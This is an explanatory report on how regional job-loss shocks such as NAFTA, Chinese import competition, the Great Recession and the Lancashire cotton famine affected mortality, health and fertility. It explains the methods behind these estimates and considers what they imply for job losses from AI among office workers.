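# What regional job-loss shocks predict about health, mortality and fertility under AI displacement

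## Job-loss shocks, and how their effects on health and births are measured

A job-loss shock is a large fall in the demand for workers that affects some places much more than others, such as when a mine closes, a car maker leaves, or cheap imports undercut local furniture plants. Economists call it job displacement when people lose their jobs because their employer closes, shrinks or drops the work, rather than because of their performance. Researchers have tracked deaths, overdoses, marriages and births, as well as wages, in affected places for decades after the shock.

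Past regional job-loss shocks are relevant again because artificial intelligence may displace office workers, meaning people in clerical, professional, technical and managerial jobs. Nobody can yet observe how that would affect death or birth rates ten years later. The nearest evidence comes from factory and mining towns, but it is not a very close match because the people who lost work there were mostly less educated. Applying it to office workers requires knowing why deaths rose after a plant closed (lost income, lost health insurance, drugs, fewer marriages) and whether the same cause would affect a laid-off accountant.

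Regional shocks let researchers compare a town that lost jobs with a similar town that didn't, in the same country and year. Comparing people with and without jobs is less reliable because illness makes some people lose their jobs, so the jobless would look unhealthy even if losing work did no harm. The national death rate is also hard to interpret because it changes with new medicines, influenza and smoking.

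The best-studied case is the China shock, the loss of manufacturing jobs in rich countries to Chinese exports, chiefly from the 1990s to about 2010. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) recounts that workers moved between industries and regions much less than economists had expected, so the losses stayed concentrated and left lasting, measurable gaps between places.

### Exposure, worked through for two towns

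A researcher cannot just rank towns by the jobs they lost. A plant may close because of something local, such as a drug problem among its workers, that also raises deaths. The usual solution is to calculate how much a town stood to lose, judging only from its mix of industries before the shock. That figure is the town's exposure:

E_i = Σ_j (s_ij × g_j)

Here s_ij is the share of place i's workers employed in industry j before the shock, and g_j is the national shock to industry j. Economists call this a shift-share measure. For the China shock, Autor and colleagues set g_j to the rise in US imports from China in industry j between 2000 and 2007, divided by the size of the US market for that industry's goods in 1991. The places are commuting zones, groups of US counties that each form one local labour market.

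Take two invented towns, Alder and Birch. Both have 30 percent of their workers in factories, but the factories make different things.

| Industry | Rise in imports, as % of US market | Share of Alder's jobs | Share of Birch's jobs | Alder's exposure | Birch's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 30 | 20% | 5% | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Food processing | 2 | 10% | 25% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
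| Total | | | | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Suppose both towns start with 900 deaths a year per 100,000 people. Ten years later, with better medicine, the rate is 879 in Alder and 858 in Birch, so Alder's rate has fallen by 21 less. Dividing this difference by the exposure gap of 4.2 gives an estimate of 5 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people for each point of exposure. Death rates fell in both towns, so "extra" means relative to the decline in Birch. Real studies apply the same logic using a regression across hundreds of places.

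American imports can also rise because American demand grows. Autor and colleagues therefore isolate the part of the rise that matches the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, which American demand should not affect. By 2019, a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4 percent of its original working-age population, or about one manufacturing worker in seven.

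### When a comparison shows cause

The estimate treats Birch as a picture of Alder without the imports. It is only as good as that picture.

Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, describe two ways to defend such an instrument. One is to argue that the shocks are as good as random. If Chinese growth hit industries more or less at random, a town's exposure is an average of random numbers and so is also as good as random, even if the towns differ in other ways. This argument needs many industries. It would fail for Alder and Birch, because furniture accounts for nearly all of the difference in their exposure, so any other problem common to furniture towns would be mistaken for an effect of imports.

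Alternatively, a researcher can rely on the shares, assuming that towns with many furniture workers and towns with few would have followed parallel paths without the imports. Borusyak and colleagues find this implausible for industry shares, because a town's mix of industries exposes it to every industrial shock, not only the one under study. They point out that studies of Chinese imports and studies of industrial robots use essentially the same past employment shares to measure exposure to two different shocks.

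An argument from the shocks must also account for how much manufacturing a town has. Services face no import competition, so a town with more factories almost automatically scores higher on import exposure, and American manufacturing was also shrinking for other reasons. Researchers therefore control for the total manufacturing share, which amounts to comparing towns like Alder and Birch that differ only in what their factories make.

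The most common check is whether death rates in harder-hit and less-affected places were already diverging before the shock. If they were, a later gap is weak evidence that the shock caused it. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2024) apply this check to the Great Recession of 2007–09 in *Lives vs. Livelihoods*. Their method assumes that no other shock to mortality had the same timing and geographic pattern as the recession. They found that death rates in the places the recession would hit hardest had been rising slightly, relative to elsewhere, before it began, and conclude that they may be understating the fall in deaths that followed. A sceptic could argue that the earlier rise was temporary and would have reversed without the recession. Finkelstein and colleagues also acknowledge that similar trends before a shock don't guarantee that the assumption holds, and that it becomes weaker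 with each year after the shock.

Researchers can also check their results by looking for effects where there should be none. Finkelstein and colleagues found essentially no change in cancer deaths, and took that as a sign that they were not picking up something unrelated to the recession. Arthi, Beach and Hanlon (2022), in *Recessions, Mortality, and Migration Bias*, studied a collapse of the English cotton industry in 1861–65. When they reran the analysis as if the collapse had happened in 1856–60, they found no rise in deaths.

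### What the studies count

**Age-adjusted mortality.** A town's raw death rate depends mainly on how old its residents are. If two towns each lose 300 of every 100,000 people under 65 per year, and 4,500 of every 100,000 older people, their raw rates will still differ when their age mixes do. The rate is 720 per 100,000 in a town where 10 percent of residents are over 65, and 1,350 where 25 percent are. Age adjustment applies the same standard population to both towns. If 12 percent of that population is over 65, both have an adjusted rate of 804. Finkelstein and colleagues use 19 age bands and the US population of 2000. Adjustment matters more than usual after a job-loss shock because young people tend to leave quickly. Autor and colleagues found that the number of 18- to 24-year-olds in the more exposed zones fell for the first five or six years before it recovered.

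Even an age-adjusted death rate mostly reflects deaths among older people. People aged 65 and over were 12 percent of Americans in 2006 but accounted for almost three quarters of deaths. A large effect on working-age people can go undetected in an all-age rate, so results by age group are more informative.

**Deaths of despair** are deaths from drug overdose, suicide and alcohol-related disease, a grouping named by the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton. Studies differ in which alcohol deaths they count. Finkelstein and colleagues' recession study counts liver disease, while *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026), a study of the North American Free Trade Agreement, adds alcohol-induced psychosis and alcohol dependence. The three causes do not necessarily rise and fall together, because liver disease usually takes years to kill and overdoses depend on which drugs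 are for sale.

The **total fertility rate** is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years with one calendar year's birth rate at each age. It is the sum of that year's births per woman at 15, at 16, and so on to the end of the forties. It doesn't describe any actual woman's life, and it can be very misleading when people start having children earlier or later than before.

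As an extreme example, suppose every woman in a country has exactly one child, at 28. One year, the women turning 28 decide to wait until 29, and everyone after them does the same. That year there are no births, so the total fertility rate is zero. The next year it returns to one, and every woman still ends up with one child.

Demographers call the delaying of births postponement. At first, postponed births and births that will never happen lower the birth rate in the same way. The only sure way to tell them apart is to count women's children at the end of their childbearing years, which takes more than twenty years for a woman who was 22 when a plant closed. A rise in births at later ages in the same places is an earlier but weaker hint that people had only waited. If the wait is long enough, postponement can also lead to childlessness or a smaller family.

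### Relative effects are not national totals

At 5 deaths per point of exposure, the invented figures imply that a town with no exposure would have seen its rate fall by 52. Some of that fall is medical progress, and some may be the shock's effect on every town, for example through cheaper goods or a national loss of confidence. Comparing towns cannot separate the two, because anything that affects all towns equally cancels out when one town's change is subtracted from another's. Economists call this problem the missing intercept.

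Autor and colleagues warn that their estimates are "relative effects in two respects". The estimates leave out anything that affected all zones equally, and they ignore spillovers between zones. If Alder's displaced workers move to Birch and compete for jobs there, Birch is no longer an unaffected comparison. The lecture slides *The Missing Intercept Problem* use the example of an earlier, widely quoted result by Autor and two co-authors, that Chinese imports explain a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment over the period studied. That figure comes from scaling up a regional estimate, which is valid only under strong assumptions.

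During the Great Recession, death rates fell in the hardest-hit places relative to the others, while the long decline in mortality slowed in the country as a whole. The slowdown may have been unrelated to the recession, or it may have been the recession's nationwide effect. Finkelstein and colleagues say that their method, which compares places, cannot tell which.

### Places are not people

A town can regain jobs even if the workers who lost theirs do not recover. Autor and colleagues tracked both individual workers and zones from 2000 to 2019. After 2010 the more exposed zones added jobs quickly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and by 2019 they had gained more jobs than the less exposed zones. But their employment-to-population ratio, the share of working-age adults with a job, was still about one percentage point lower. The new jobs went largely to people other than the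 original factory workers, many of them foreign-born or too young to work when the shock began. The original workers were more likely to leave work or take lower-paid jobs.

A place's death rate in 2019 partly reflects newcomers and neighbours who never lost a job. In the English cotton districts, Arthi and colleagues found that the annual death rate rose by about 2.5 per 1,000 in households whose head worked in cotton, and by about 3.0 where the head provided local services. Dividing a town's extra deaths by its lost jobs would therefore overstate the danger to each displaced worker. Studies that follow individual displaced workers miss the effects on their neighbours.

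### Migration that nobody counts

Officials count deaths every year but count the population properly only at a census. Suppose Alder has 10,000 people and 100 deaths a year, and 500 people leave without the statisticians noticing. If nobody's risk of dying changes, Alder now has 95 deaths a year, still divided by 10,000, so its death rate seems to fall by 5 percent. If the 500 go to Birch, its rate seems to rise by 5 percent. Finkelstein and colleagues attribute a 2.3 percent fall in mortality to the Great Recession, which is smaller than either of these errors.

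Arthi and colleagues found that migration distorted local death counts during the Lancashire cotton famine. Britain's mills bought 70 percent of their raw cotton from the American South until the Civil War cut off the supply, and by the winter of 1862 roughly half a million people in the cotton regions depended on relief. Some registrars nonetheless reported fewer deaths, and one credited fresh air, less drinking and better nursing of children. But many workers had left, and the registrars counted only deaths in their own districts.

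To address this problem, Arthi and colleagues matched death records for 1861–65 by name and age to the 1861 census, taken just before the shock, and assigned each death to the district where the person was living then. They did the same for 1851–55 as a baseline. The table gives the change in annual deaths per 1,000 people in the cotton districts, relative to districts farther away.

| Age | Deaths assigned to where people died | Deaths assigned to where people lived before |
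|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | −4.7 | +0.2 |
| 25–34 | −1.5 | +0.9 |
| 45–54 | −0.6 | +3.1 |
| 55–64 | +0.3 | +6.7 |
| Over 64 | +2.1 | +13.5 |

On the corrected figures, the shortage caused about 24,000 extra deaths, or 9.5 percent of all deaths in the cotton districts. The matching links only 6 or 7 percent of deaths, some of them wrongly, and misses most infants. But the results held up when Dupraz (2023) reran the analysis in *Recession, Mortality, and Migration Bias*, and stricter age matching made the effect larger.

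Migration does not invalidate every modern estimate. The distortion depends on how many people move and how well official figures track those moves, and net movement out of the zones hit by Chinese imports was small. Finkelstein and colleagues tested for this distortion in the Great Recession by following older Americans enrolled in Medicare, the public health insurance programme, based on where they lived before the recession, and their results held.

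### What form AI displacement might take

Layoffs from AI could be concentrated in certain places, such as towns that depend on call centres or insurance back offices. The exposure formula would then work much as before, but with the tasks people do instead of the goods they make.

Job losses from AI could also be spread across the whole country. In *AI versus the China Shock*, the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, reports that the ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. The group therefore expects AI to do less damage than the China shock did, because local economies absorb small losses all the time and because interest-rate cuts can help when demand is weak nationwide but do little for a single struggling town. However, its AI measure is based on ratings of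 which tasks AI could speed up, not on jobs lost, and one large employer closing an office could still concentrate the harm. The group also grants that comparisons with past shocks would be pointless if AI displaced workers fast enough and on a large enough scale.

Job losses spread evenly across regions would be harder to study, whatever their size. Exposure would differ so little between places that nearly all of the effect would be in the missing intercept, and a careful regional study could find almost nothing even as the national death rate or birth rate changed.

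Employers might instead lay off hardly anyone but stop hiring beginners. This would not be displacement in the strict sense, because few people would lose jobs, but it would harm people in their late teens and twenties. Few people die at that age, so a ten-year study of mortality could easily miss the harm. Births might respond sooner, because many people would otherwise be starting families at that age. Hannes Schwandt and Till von Wachter, cited by Finkelstein and colleagues, found that Americans who reached working age when unemployment in their state was high earned less in the long run and died at higher rates several decades later.

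## Trade competition and deaths in American regions

Two changes in American trade policy came close to being experiments. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) opened the country to Mexican goods from 1994, and a law passed in October 2000 made normal trade relations with China permanent. Each change had a known date and threatened some industries far more than others, so researchers can compare regions by how exposed their industries were.

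### Measuring exposure to NAFTA

NAFTA phased out tariffs between the United States, Mexico and Canada over 10 to 15 years. Trade with Canada was already mostly tariff-free, so the main change for Americans was competition from Mexico. Economists generally expected a small benefit. Trade with Mexico was about 1.4 percent of US GDP, and American tariffs on Mexican goods averaged about 2 percent.

Averages of that kind say little about a town that lives off one protected industry. Finkelstein and colleagues measured the exposure of 722 commuting zones with the same shift-share formula as the China studies. Here the shock to industry j is

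g_j = t_j × a_j

where t_j is the US tariff on the industry's goods in 1990 and a_j is Mexico's advantage in making them, judged from its exports to countries other than the United States. If Mexico supplied 3 percent of the world's clothing exports but only 1 percent of its exports overall, a_j for clothing would be about 3. A zone was highly exposed if many of its workers in 1980 made goods that tariffs protected and that Mexico was already good at selling. Most such zones were in the Southeast and in parts of the Midwest such as Michigan. The mountain states mostly escaped.

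Finkelstein and colleagues controlled for each zone's region, manufacturing share, education, racial mix and share of jobs that were easy to automate or move abroad.

In 1993, the most exposed quarter of zones already had about 42 more deaths a year per 100,000 people than the least exposed quarter. But from 1986 to 1993, death rates in more and less exposed zones moved in parallel, and so did employment.

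### Death rates after 1994

Mortality in the most and least exposed zones diverged after 1994. Relative to the least exposed quarter of zones, annual age-adjusted mortality in the most exposed quarter was on average 1.0 percent higher in 1994–2000 and 2.7 percent higher in 2001–08, or 1.9 percent higher over the whole period. Job losses also grew gradually as the tariffs came down. About 80 percent of the lost jobs were in manufacturing, which had provided 19 percent of employment in 1993.

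The average zone had about a third of the exposure that separates those two quarters, which gives the headline figure of a 0.68 percent rise in annual mortality from NAFTA. That is about six more deaths a year per 100,000 people, on a base of roughly 900. Unlike the 1.9 percent figure, this one assumes that NAFTA had no effect in a zone with no exposure.

The result changed little when Finkelstein and colleagues controlled for Chinese imports, or for the places where the maker of the painkiller OxyContin first marketed it most heavily. It also held when they compared southern zones only with each other, though it was somewhat smaller when they used counties instead of commuting zones. If people had left the exposed zones without being counted, death rates there would have looked too low. The researchers also found no net fall in population, but a population count cannot show whether the people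 who left were healthier than those who replaced them.

The increase varied widely by age. The table gives the rise in mortality over 1994–2008 in the most exposed quarter of zones, relative to the least exposed.

| Age in 1994 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| 25–44 | 8.9% | 3.5% |
| 45–64 | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.1% |

Men aged 25 to 44 had the largest rise in mortality and the largest fall in employment. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that employment fell about twice as much for these men as for women of the same age. But because most deaths occur at older ages, people over 65 accounted for about half of the extra deaths, and men aged 25 to 64 for about a third.

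### What people died of

Deaths from nearly every major cause rose. Among men aged 25 to 44 in 1994, deaths from infectious disease rose by 11 percent, from metabolic disease by 15 percent and from mental illness by 14 percent, while the increase in deaths from heart and circulatory disease was too small to distinguish from zero. The infectious-disease figure calls for some caution because AIDS was then a leading cause of death among men this age, and AIDS deaths fell steeply once better drugs arrived in 1996. If they fell more slowly in the exposed places for reasons unrelated to NAFTA, the estimate would wrongly include that difference as an effect of NAFTA.

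Deaths of despair also rose in the population as a whole, with clear increases in drug deaths and suicides. Among men aged 25 to 44, the clear increase was in alcohol-related deaths. But these causes make up a very small share of all deaths, so most of the additional deaths from NAFTA were due to ordinary illness.

Deaths may have risen across so many causes because lost work damaged people's health generally, or because the exposed places were getting sicker for some other reason. The parallel paths before 1994 make the second explanation less likely, but they don't rule out a separate problem that began around the same time.

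Boudreaux (2026) objects in *Did NAFTA Kill People?* that employers destroyed manufacturing jobs faster in 1958–80 than in NAFTA's first 15 years (1.6 percent a month against 1.3), yet American life expectancy rose from 69.5 to 73.0 years over the earlier period. This doesn't really answer Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that mortality in exposed places was higher than it would otherwise have been. That can happen while national life expectancy rises, as it did after 1994. The job-destruction rate also includes jobs that another factory soon replaced.

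Boudreaux's argument about the number of jobs lost is stronger. A think tank that opposed NAFTA estimated that the agreement destroyed about 3,900 jobs a month, out of roughly 206,000 manufacturing jobs that disappeared monthly for all reasons. If so few losses raised mortality measurably, either each one was very dangerous or the harm spread well beyond the workers who lost their jobs.

### A second NAFTA study

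Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026), in *The Silk Road of Ashes*, independently studied the same agreement with a similar method. They found that mortality at ages 25 to 55 rose by 2.1 percent in high-exposure areas relative to low-exposure areas. Finkelstein and colleagues also found an increase, but most of their estimates for working-age adults are larger.

The two studies differ more over why deaths rose. Noghanibehambari and Fletcher list falling income and wealth, more disability and a loss of health insurance, especially private insurance, as possible explanations. Finkelstein and colleagues found no change in the share of people with insurance, only a shift towards Medicare among people aged 45 to 64, presumably because more of them qualified for it through disability benefits. The disagreement matters for preventing these deaths, because the findings of Finkelstein and colleagues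 give little reason to think that losing insurance contributed to them.

They may also differ on deaths of despair. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trade shocks and rising deaths* (2025), which summarises what appears to be an earlier version of the Noghanibehambari and Fletcher study, reports that deaths from infectious disease, cancer, heart disease and suicide rose, but deaths of despair as a group did not. The increase was mainly among white people.

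Noghanibehambari and Fletcher also roughly estimate that mortality rose by 7.3 percent among workers who lost their jobs. Finkelstein and colleagues put the equivalent figure at 15 percent and note that it is within the range found in studies that follow individual laid-off workers. But their calculation assumes that all the extra deaths in a zone were among displaced workers, when half were among people over 65. The agreement with the individual studies therefore supports their estimate less than it appears to.

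### Setting lost life against cheaper goods

NAFTA also made goods cheaper. Finkelstein and colleagues asked whether that gain was worth the lives. They combine the two in one formula, which gives the net effect on a typical person as a percentage of lifetime consumption:

net effect ≈ Δ + dT × (V/c + 1/(γ − 1))

Δ is the gain through wages and prices, set at 0.11 percent based on an earlier economic model of NAFTA. dT is the percentage change in life expectancy, and V/c is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. γ measures risk aversion and is set at 2, so the last term equals 1.

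For a man aged 45, the mortality estimates imply that life expectancy fell by 0.0926 percent, equivalent to 3 percent of such men losing a year of life or each losing about eleven days. If a year of life is worth two years' consumption, the net effect is 0.11 − 0.0926 × 3, a loss of 0.17 percent. At five years' consumption, the loss is 0.45 percent. With these inputs, NAFTA would produce a net gain only if a year of life were worth less than about a fifth of a year's consumption, far below any value economists normally use.

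So the sign depends little on the value placed on a life and more on whether the inputs are right. The 0.11 percent leaves out possible gains from new technology and investment and possible losses from unemployment. The mortality estimate is a relative effect, but the calculation treats it as a national one. Finkelstein and colleagues checked whether higher national income might have lengthened lives everywhere, and allowing for this only lowered the figure from 0.0926 to 0.0902.

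Adding the deaths to the lost income could also count the same loss twice. If people already choose the habits and medical spending that suit them best, and those choices don't harm anyone else, standard economic theory implies that a small change in them does people almost no harm beyond the lost income that prompted it. Finkelstein and colleagues accept this, but suggest that deaths may still be a useful sign of large losses among a few people, which average consumption figures would not reveal.

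They call the exercise highly stylised and say it is not a definitive verdict on NAFTA. The abstract of their February 2026 draft still featured it prominently, but the revised abstract leaves it out.

*NAFTA and Mortality* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, objects to the framing as a whole. The mortality estimates cover competition from Mexican imports, but NAFTA also increased American exports and presumably created factory jobs in Mexico, which may have affected Mexican lives. The welfare calculation includes cheaper goods for Americans but leaves out Mexico. The post also suggests a useful test in Canada, where factories faced Mexican competition too. If death rates in Canadian factory towns did not rise, then imports alone were not enough to cause the American deaths, and American social policy would be partly responsible.

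### Normal trade with China, and overdoses

The second experiment involved a tariff increase that was threatened but never took effect. China's goods had entered the United States at low "normal trade relations" rates since 1980, but only because the president renewed the arrangement every year. Without renewal, most would have faced the high rates that Congress set in 1930. The House of Representatives voted to end the arrangement in 1990, 1991 and 1992, and it survived because the Senate did not act. The risk of higher tariffs discouraged American firms from moving production to China and Chinese firms from expanding for the American market. In October 2000 Congress removed that risk by making the low rates permanent.

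Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, measured each industry's exposure by the size of the threatened tariff increase, which was the gap between the 1930 rate and the low rate. The gap averaged 30 percentage points and varied widely across industries. In a November 2018 draft with the same abstract as the published article, Pierce and Schott (2018) report that 79 percent of the variation in the gap comes from the 1930 rates. Congress could hardly have set those rates to help or hurt industries that were in trouble 70 years later. To measure each county's exposure, Pierce and Schott again weighted the industry figures by local job shares, here from 1990.

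The study covered deaths in about 3,100 counties from 1990 to 2013. Before 2000, overdose deaths followed similar trends in counties more and less exposed to trade competition. Afterwards, counties at the 75th percentile of exposure had 2 to 3 more overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people, relative to counties at the 25th percentile. This was a large increase compared with the average overdose rate of 5 per 100,000 in 2000. Suicide and alcohol-related liver disease showed little relationship with exposure.

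Pierce and Schott found an increase in overdoses only among white people, and it was somewhat sharper for men than for women. The white death rate rose with exposure at most working ages from 20 to 54.

The racial difference is hard to explain by who worked in factories, since white people held 84 percent of manufacturing jobs in 1999 and made up 82 percent of the population. Pierce and Schott suggest that white workers were over-represented in the better-paid factory jobs and so had more income and status to lose. They also note that other racial groups live in fewer places, which makes estimates for them less precise. Estimates near zero for Black or Hispanic workers are therefore weak evidence that they were not harmed.

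Men held 68 percent of manufacturing jobs, which makes a sharper effect among them easier to understand. Unemployment rose by 1 to 2 percentage points in the more exposed counties, and disability payments also rose. Workers who applied for disability benefits may have received their first opioid prescriptions through that process. Researchers dispute whether lost jobs or the supply of drugs did more to cause the overdoses, although adding controls for state opioid laws barely changed the estimate.

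### From suicide to overdoses

Pierce and Schott (2016), an early working paper, emphasized suicide more than overdoses. The same increase in exposure was associated with a 4.0 percent rise in the suicide rate, mostly among white men, while the result for accidental poisoning, which includes overdoses, was sensitive to the choice of controls. Pierce and Schott (2017) reported a 4.4 percent rise in suicide and a 25 percent rise in overdoses. The suicide result had disappeared by the 2018 draft.

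The suicide finding in the paper's superseded draft probably faded partly because the effect was small in absolute terms. The average suicide rate was about 10 per 100,000 people a year, so a 4 percent rise amounts to less than half a death per 100,000, and a modest change in method can erase it. The overdose result grew stronger and is the more reliable of the two.

The 2016 working paper also reported fewer fatal heart attacks in exposed counties, perhaps because fewer people did heavy physical work. In the 2018 draft, Pierce and Schott found no relationship between trade exposure and deaths from any of 16 broad categories of internal disease, including cancer and respiratory illness.

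Pierce and Schott found no effect on deaths from ordinary diseases, which is hard to reconcile with newer evidence. Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of import competition from China raised the death rate from all causes, across all ages, by 222 per 100,000 over ten years, or 2.5 percent. That is 22 deaths a year per 100,000 people. The average rate of deaths of despair in 2000 was only 20, so most of the increase must have come from ordinary diseases. The two teams measured exposure differently and used different areas and controls. The overdose finding is well supported, but until somebody runs both methods on the same data, the claim that Chinese competition raised deaths from disease rests mainly on one study.

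Pierce and Schott suggest that their results may offer insight into job losses from automation or AI if those losses are "similarly sudden and geographically concentrated".

### Health short of death

Deaths are a late and incomplete measure of damage to health. Finkelstein and colleagues also used a yearly government survey of about 40,000 people. In zones more exposed to NAFTA, more people described their health as fair or poor, and more said health problems limited their usual activities. Both increases were clear for the population as a whole. Smoking also rose, especially among men aged 45 to 64 in 1994, while the share getting flu shots did not change. Smoking usually takes decades to kill, so some of its effect on deaths may have come after 2008, when the study ends.

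*The Health Toll of Import Competition* (Adda and Fawaz, 2020) uses more than 40 million individual records of health and mortality. Imports reduced employment and income only in areas where many jobs consisted of routine tasks. Physical and mental health also worsened there and stayed worse for a long time, as one would expect if losing work caused the harm. People in these areas used less health care but went to hospital more, for conditions that were harder to treat, which suggests that they had put off seeing a doctor. The survey evidence on NAFTA instead shows some increase in doctor visits, though not in every group.

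Adda and Fawaz also found that manufacturing workers' risk of dying rose by up to 6 percent for each extra billion dollars of imports. This does not explain why so many people without factory jobs died.

### Deaths among people who had no job to lose

Most of the NAFTA-linked deaths among people over 65 cannot have resulted directly from losing a job. Losing health insurance cannot explain them either, because Medicare covers nearly all Americans of that age.

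Factory closures could have lowered deaths by reducing air pollution. Finkelstein and colleagues found no change in pollution, but their test was weak because only 234 counties, with 40 percent of the population, had measurements for every year.

Weaker public services are another possible explanation. Pierce and Schott cite work by Feler and Senses showing that local governments provided fewer public goods in places that faced more import competition. Such cuts could harm all residents of a town, including those who never worked there. However, this evidence is about services, not deaths, and it does not explain why women accounted for three quarters of the extra deaths among older people.

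Working conditions may explain some deaths among people who kept their jobs. Pierce and Schott cite research by McManus and Schaur, who linked Chinese competition to more workplace injuries, possibly because firms skimped on safety to survive. This explanation cannot apply to retired people.

Finkelstein and colleagues favour lost family support as the explanation for the extra deaths among older women. Most of those deaths were among widows, and national survey data for 1994–2008 show that widows over 65 received about twice as much money from children and grandchildren as married women of the same age. If a son lost his factory job, his mother might lose part of her income. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody observed those payments falling in the exposed zones, and widows differ from wives in other ways, such as being older and more often living alone. Widows may also have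 lost time and care if laid-off sons moved away to find work.

They suspect something similar for people who were under 25 in 1994, who made up a little under a tenth of the extra deaths, because households with less money had less to spend on their children. Another explanation that fits at least as well is that these young people hadn't lost jobs to NAFTA themselves but may have been harmed by a lack of job openings. Someone aged 15 in 1994 was 29 by 2008, so many in this group were adults for much of the period and had started their working lives where factory jobs were disappearing.

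The family-support explanation also has trouble accounting for the Great Recession. Older people's adult children lost jobs then too, yet Finkelstein and colleagues found that death rates among older people fell in the places hit hardest. If the children's lost wages alone were enough to kill older people, those death rates should have risen.

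## Why recessions lower death rates and factory decline raises them

The trade studies suggest that deaths rise when a region loses jobs, but most research on recessions has found that an area's death rate tends to fall when its unemployment rises. In 2026 Finkelstein and colleagues identified what distinguishes the two cases, but not why that difference matters.

### Fewer deaths in bad times

The economist Christopher Ruhm made the recession finding well known. Ruhm (1996), in *Are Recessions Good For Your Health?*, found that total deaths and nine of ten major causes rose when the economy was strong. A journal published the paper in 2000, and many later studies copied its method, a regression of the form

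ln(M_jt) = α_j + λ_t + γU_jt + controls

M_jt is the death rate in state j in year t, and U_jt is the state's unemployment rate. α_j controls for lasting differences between states, such as the different lifestyles of Nevada and Utah. λ_t controls for changes that affect every state in the same year, such as a new heart drug. γ is then the proportional change in the death rate when one state's unemployment rate rises by one percentage point relative to the others.

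*Recessions, Healthy No More?* (Ruhm 2013) restates the main estimates for 1972–91. A one-point rise in unemployment cut total deaths by 0.5 percent and vehicle-accident deaths by 3.0 percent. Cancer deaths did not change, and suicides rose by 1.3 percent. *Deaths Rise in Good Economic Times* (Gerdtham and Ruhm 2006) found a similar pattern in 23 OECD countries, where each one-point fall in unemployment was associated with 0.4 percent more deaths.

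A town's death rate can fall even if losing a job makes its laid-off workers die sooner, because most people who die in any year are too old to be working. Halliday, in *Are Recessions Bad for Your Health?*, reports that a one-point rise in unemployment in 1984–93 raised working-age men's risk of dying within a year by 6 percent, with no effect on women or older people. Total deaths could still have fallen. But the finding conflicts with Ruhm's 1996 paper, in which deaths at ages 20 to 44 rose and fell with the economy more closely than deaths at older ages.

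The link between downturns and lower mortality also seemed to fade. Ruhm extended the data to 2009 and found that total mortality, which had clearly fallen in downturns, had become almost unrelated to unemployment. In downturns, deaths from heart disease and transport accidents still fell, but deaths from cancer and accidental poisoning had begun to rise. Ruhm suggests that patients' finances mattered more because cancer treatment had become expensive, and that distressed people were increasingly taking drugs that can kill in overdose.

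### The Great Recession

Many experts therefore expected the Great Recession to have raised American mortality. Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed more than 300 experts in 2023, and half predicted an increase, while only 27 percent predicted a decrease.

They estimated that for each percentage point that unemployment rose in a commuting zone between 2007 and 2009, the zone's death rate fell by 0.5 percent relative to other zones. Unemployment rose by about 4.6 points in the typical zone, which implies a 2.3 percent fall in mortality, about as much as mortality normally improves in two years. The lower death rates lasted at least ten years, although the estimate for 2010–16 is much less precise than the one for 2007–09.

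Uncounted migration may account for part of the fall in death rates. Among older Medicare enrollees, the estimated fall per percentage-point rise in unemployment was 0.51 percent using current addresses and 0.37 percent after correcting for moves since 2003. These figures are statistically indistinguishable, but the smaller one is probably safer to use.

Ruhm's method may have missed an effect like this because it compares each year's deaths with unemployment in the same year. If deaths stay low after jobs return, death rates look similar in years of high and low unemployment, and the link between unemployment and deaths seems to disappear.

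The entire fall in the death rate occurred among people with a high-school degree or less. Over 2007–16 their death rate dropped by 1.3 percent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, while the rate for people with more education showed no clear change. About three quarters of the avoided deaths were among people aged 65 and over, and nearly half were from heart and circulatory disease. Suicides also fell, by 1.7 percent per point in 2010–16, whereas Ruhm had found that they rose in earlier downturns.

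These are relative effects, but national data suggest that downturns generally lower deaths in the country as a whole. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) puts the fall at 0.3 percent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment in ordinary times, with a further 1.4 percent drop in severe recessions. But national figures are hard to interpret, and other historical evidence on severe recessions conflicts with this. Finkelstein and colleagues cite a study of almost three dozen countries over two centuries in which mortality was lower in small recessions but higher in large ones.

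### Free time, nursing homes and cleaner air

Ruhm's original explanation was that people who work less have more time to exercise, rest and see a doctor. Finkelstein and colleagues found little support for it. Most of the avoided deaths were among older people, and the local downturn barely affected their incomes. Deaths also fell immediately and the effect did not grow, whereas the benefits of quitting smoking build up over 10 to 15 years. Surveys showed no clear change in smoking, drinking, exercise or weight, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out sizeable improvements. People with less money might also have bought less alcohol and fewer drugs, but liver disease, homicide, suicide and drug poisoning accounted for less than 7 percent of the total reduction in deaths.

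Infectious disease also explains little. Influenza and pneumonia caused about 2 percent of deaths before the recession, and the fall in those deaths was too small to distinguish from zero.

A more promising idea was that recessions improve care for older people. Care work pays little and needs little formal training, so nursing homes can hire more easily when other employers are not recruiting. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* (Stevens, Miller and colleagues, 2015) found that the extra deaths when the economy was strong were mostly among older people, especially women and nursing-home residents. It also found that nursing-home staffing rose when the economy weakened, with estimates implying a 3 percent increase in employment for each percentage-point rise in unemployment.

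The same thing does not seem to have happened in the Great Recession. Finkelstein and colleagues found no increase in nursing hours per resident in harder-hit areas. Death rates fell by 0.5 percent per point both among people in nursing homes and among other older people. If better staffing had saved lives, they should have fallen more in nursing homes. Better staffing may still have mattered in the earlier recessions that Stevens and colleagues studied.

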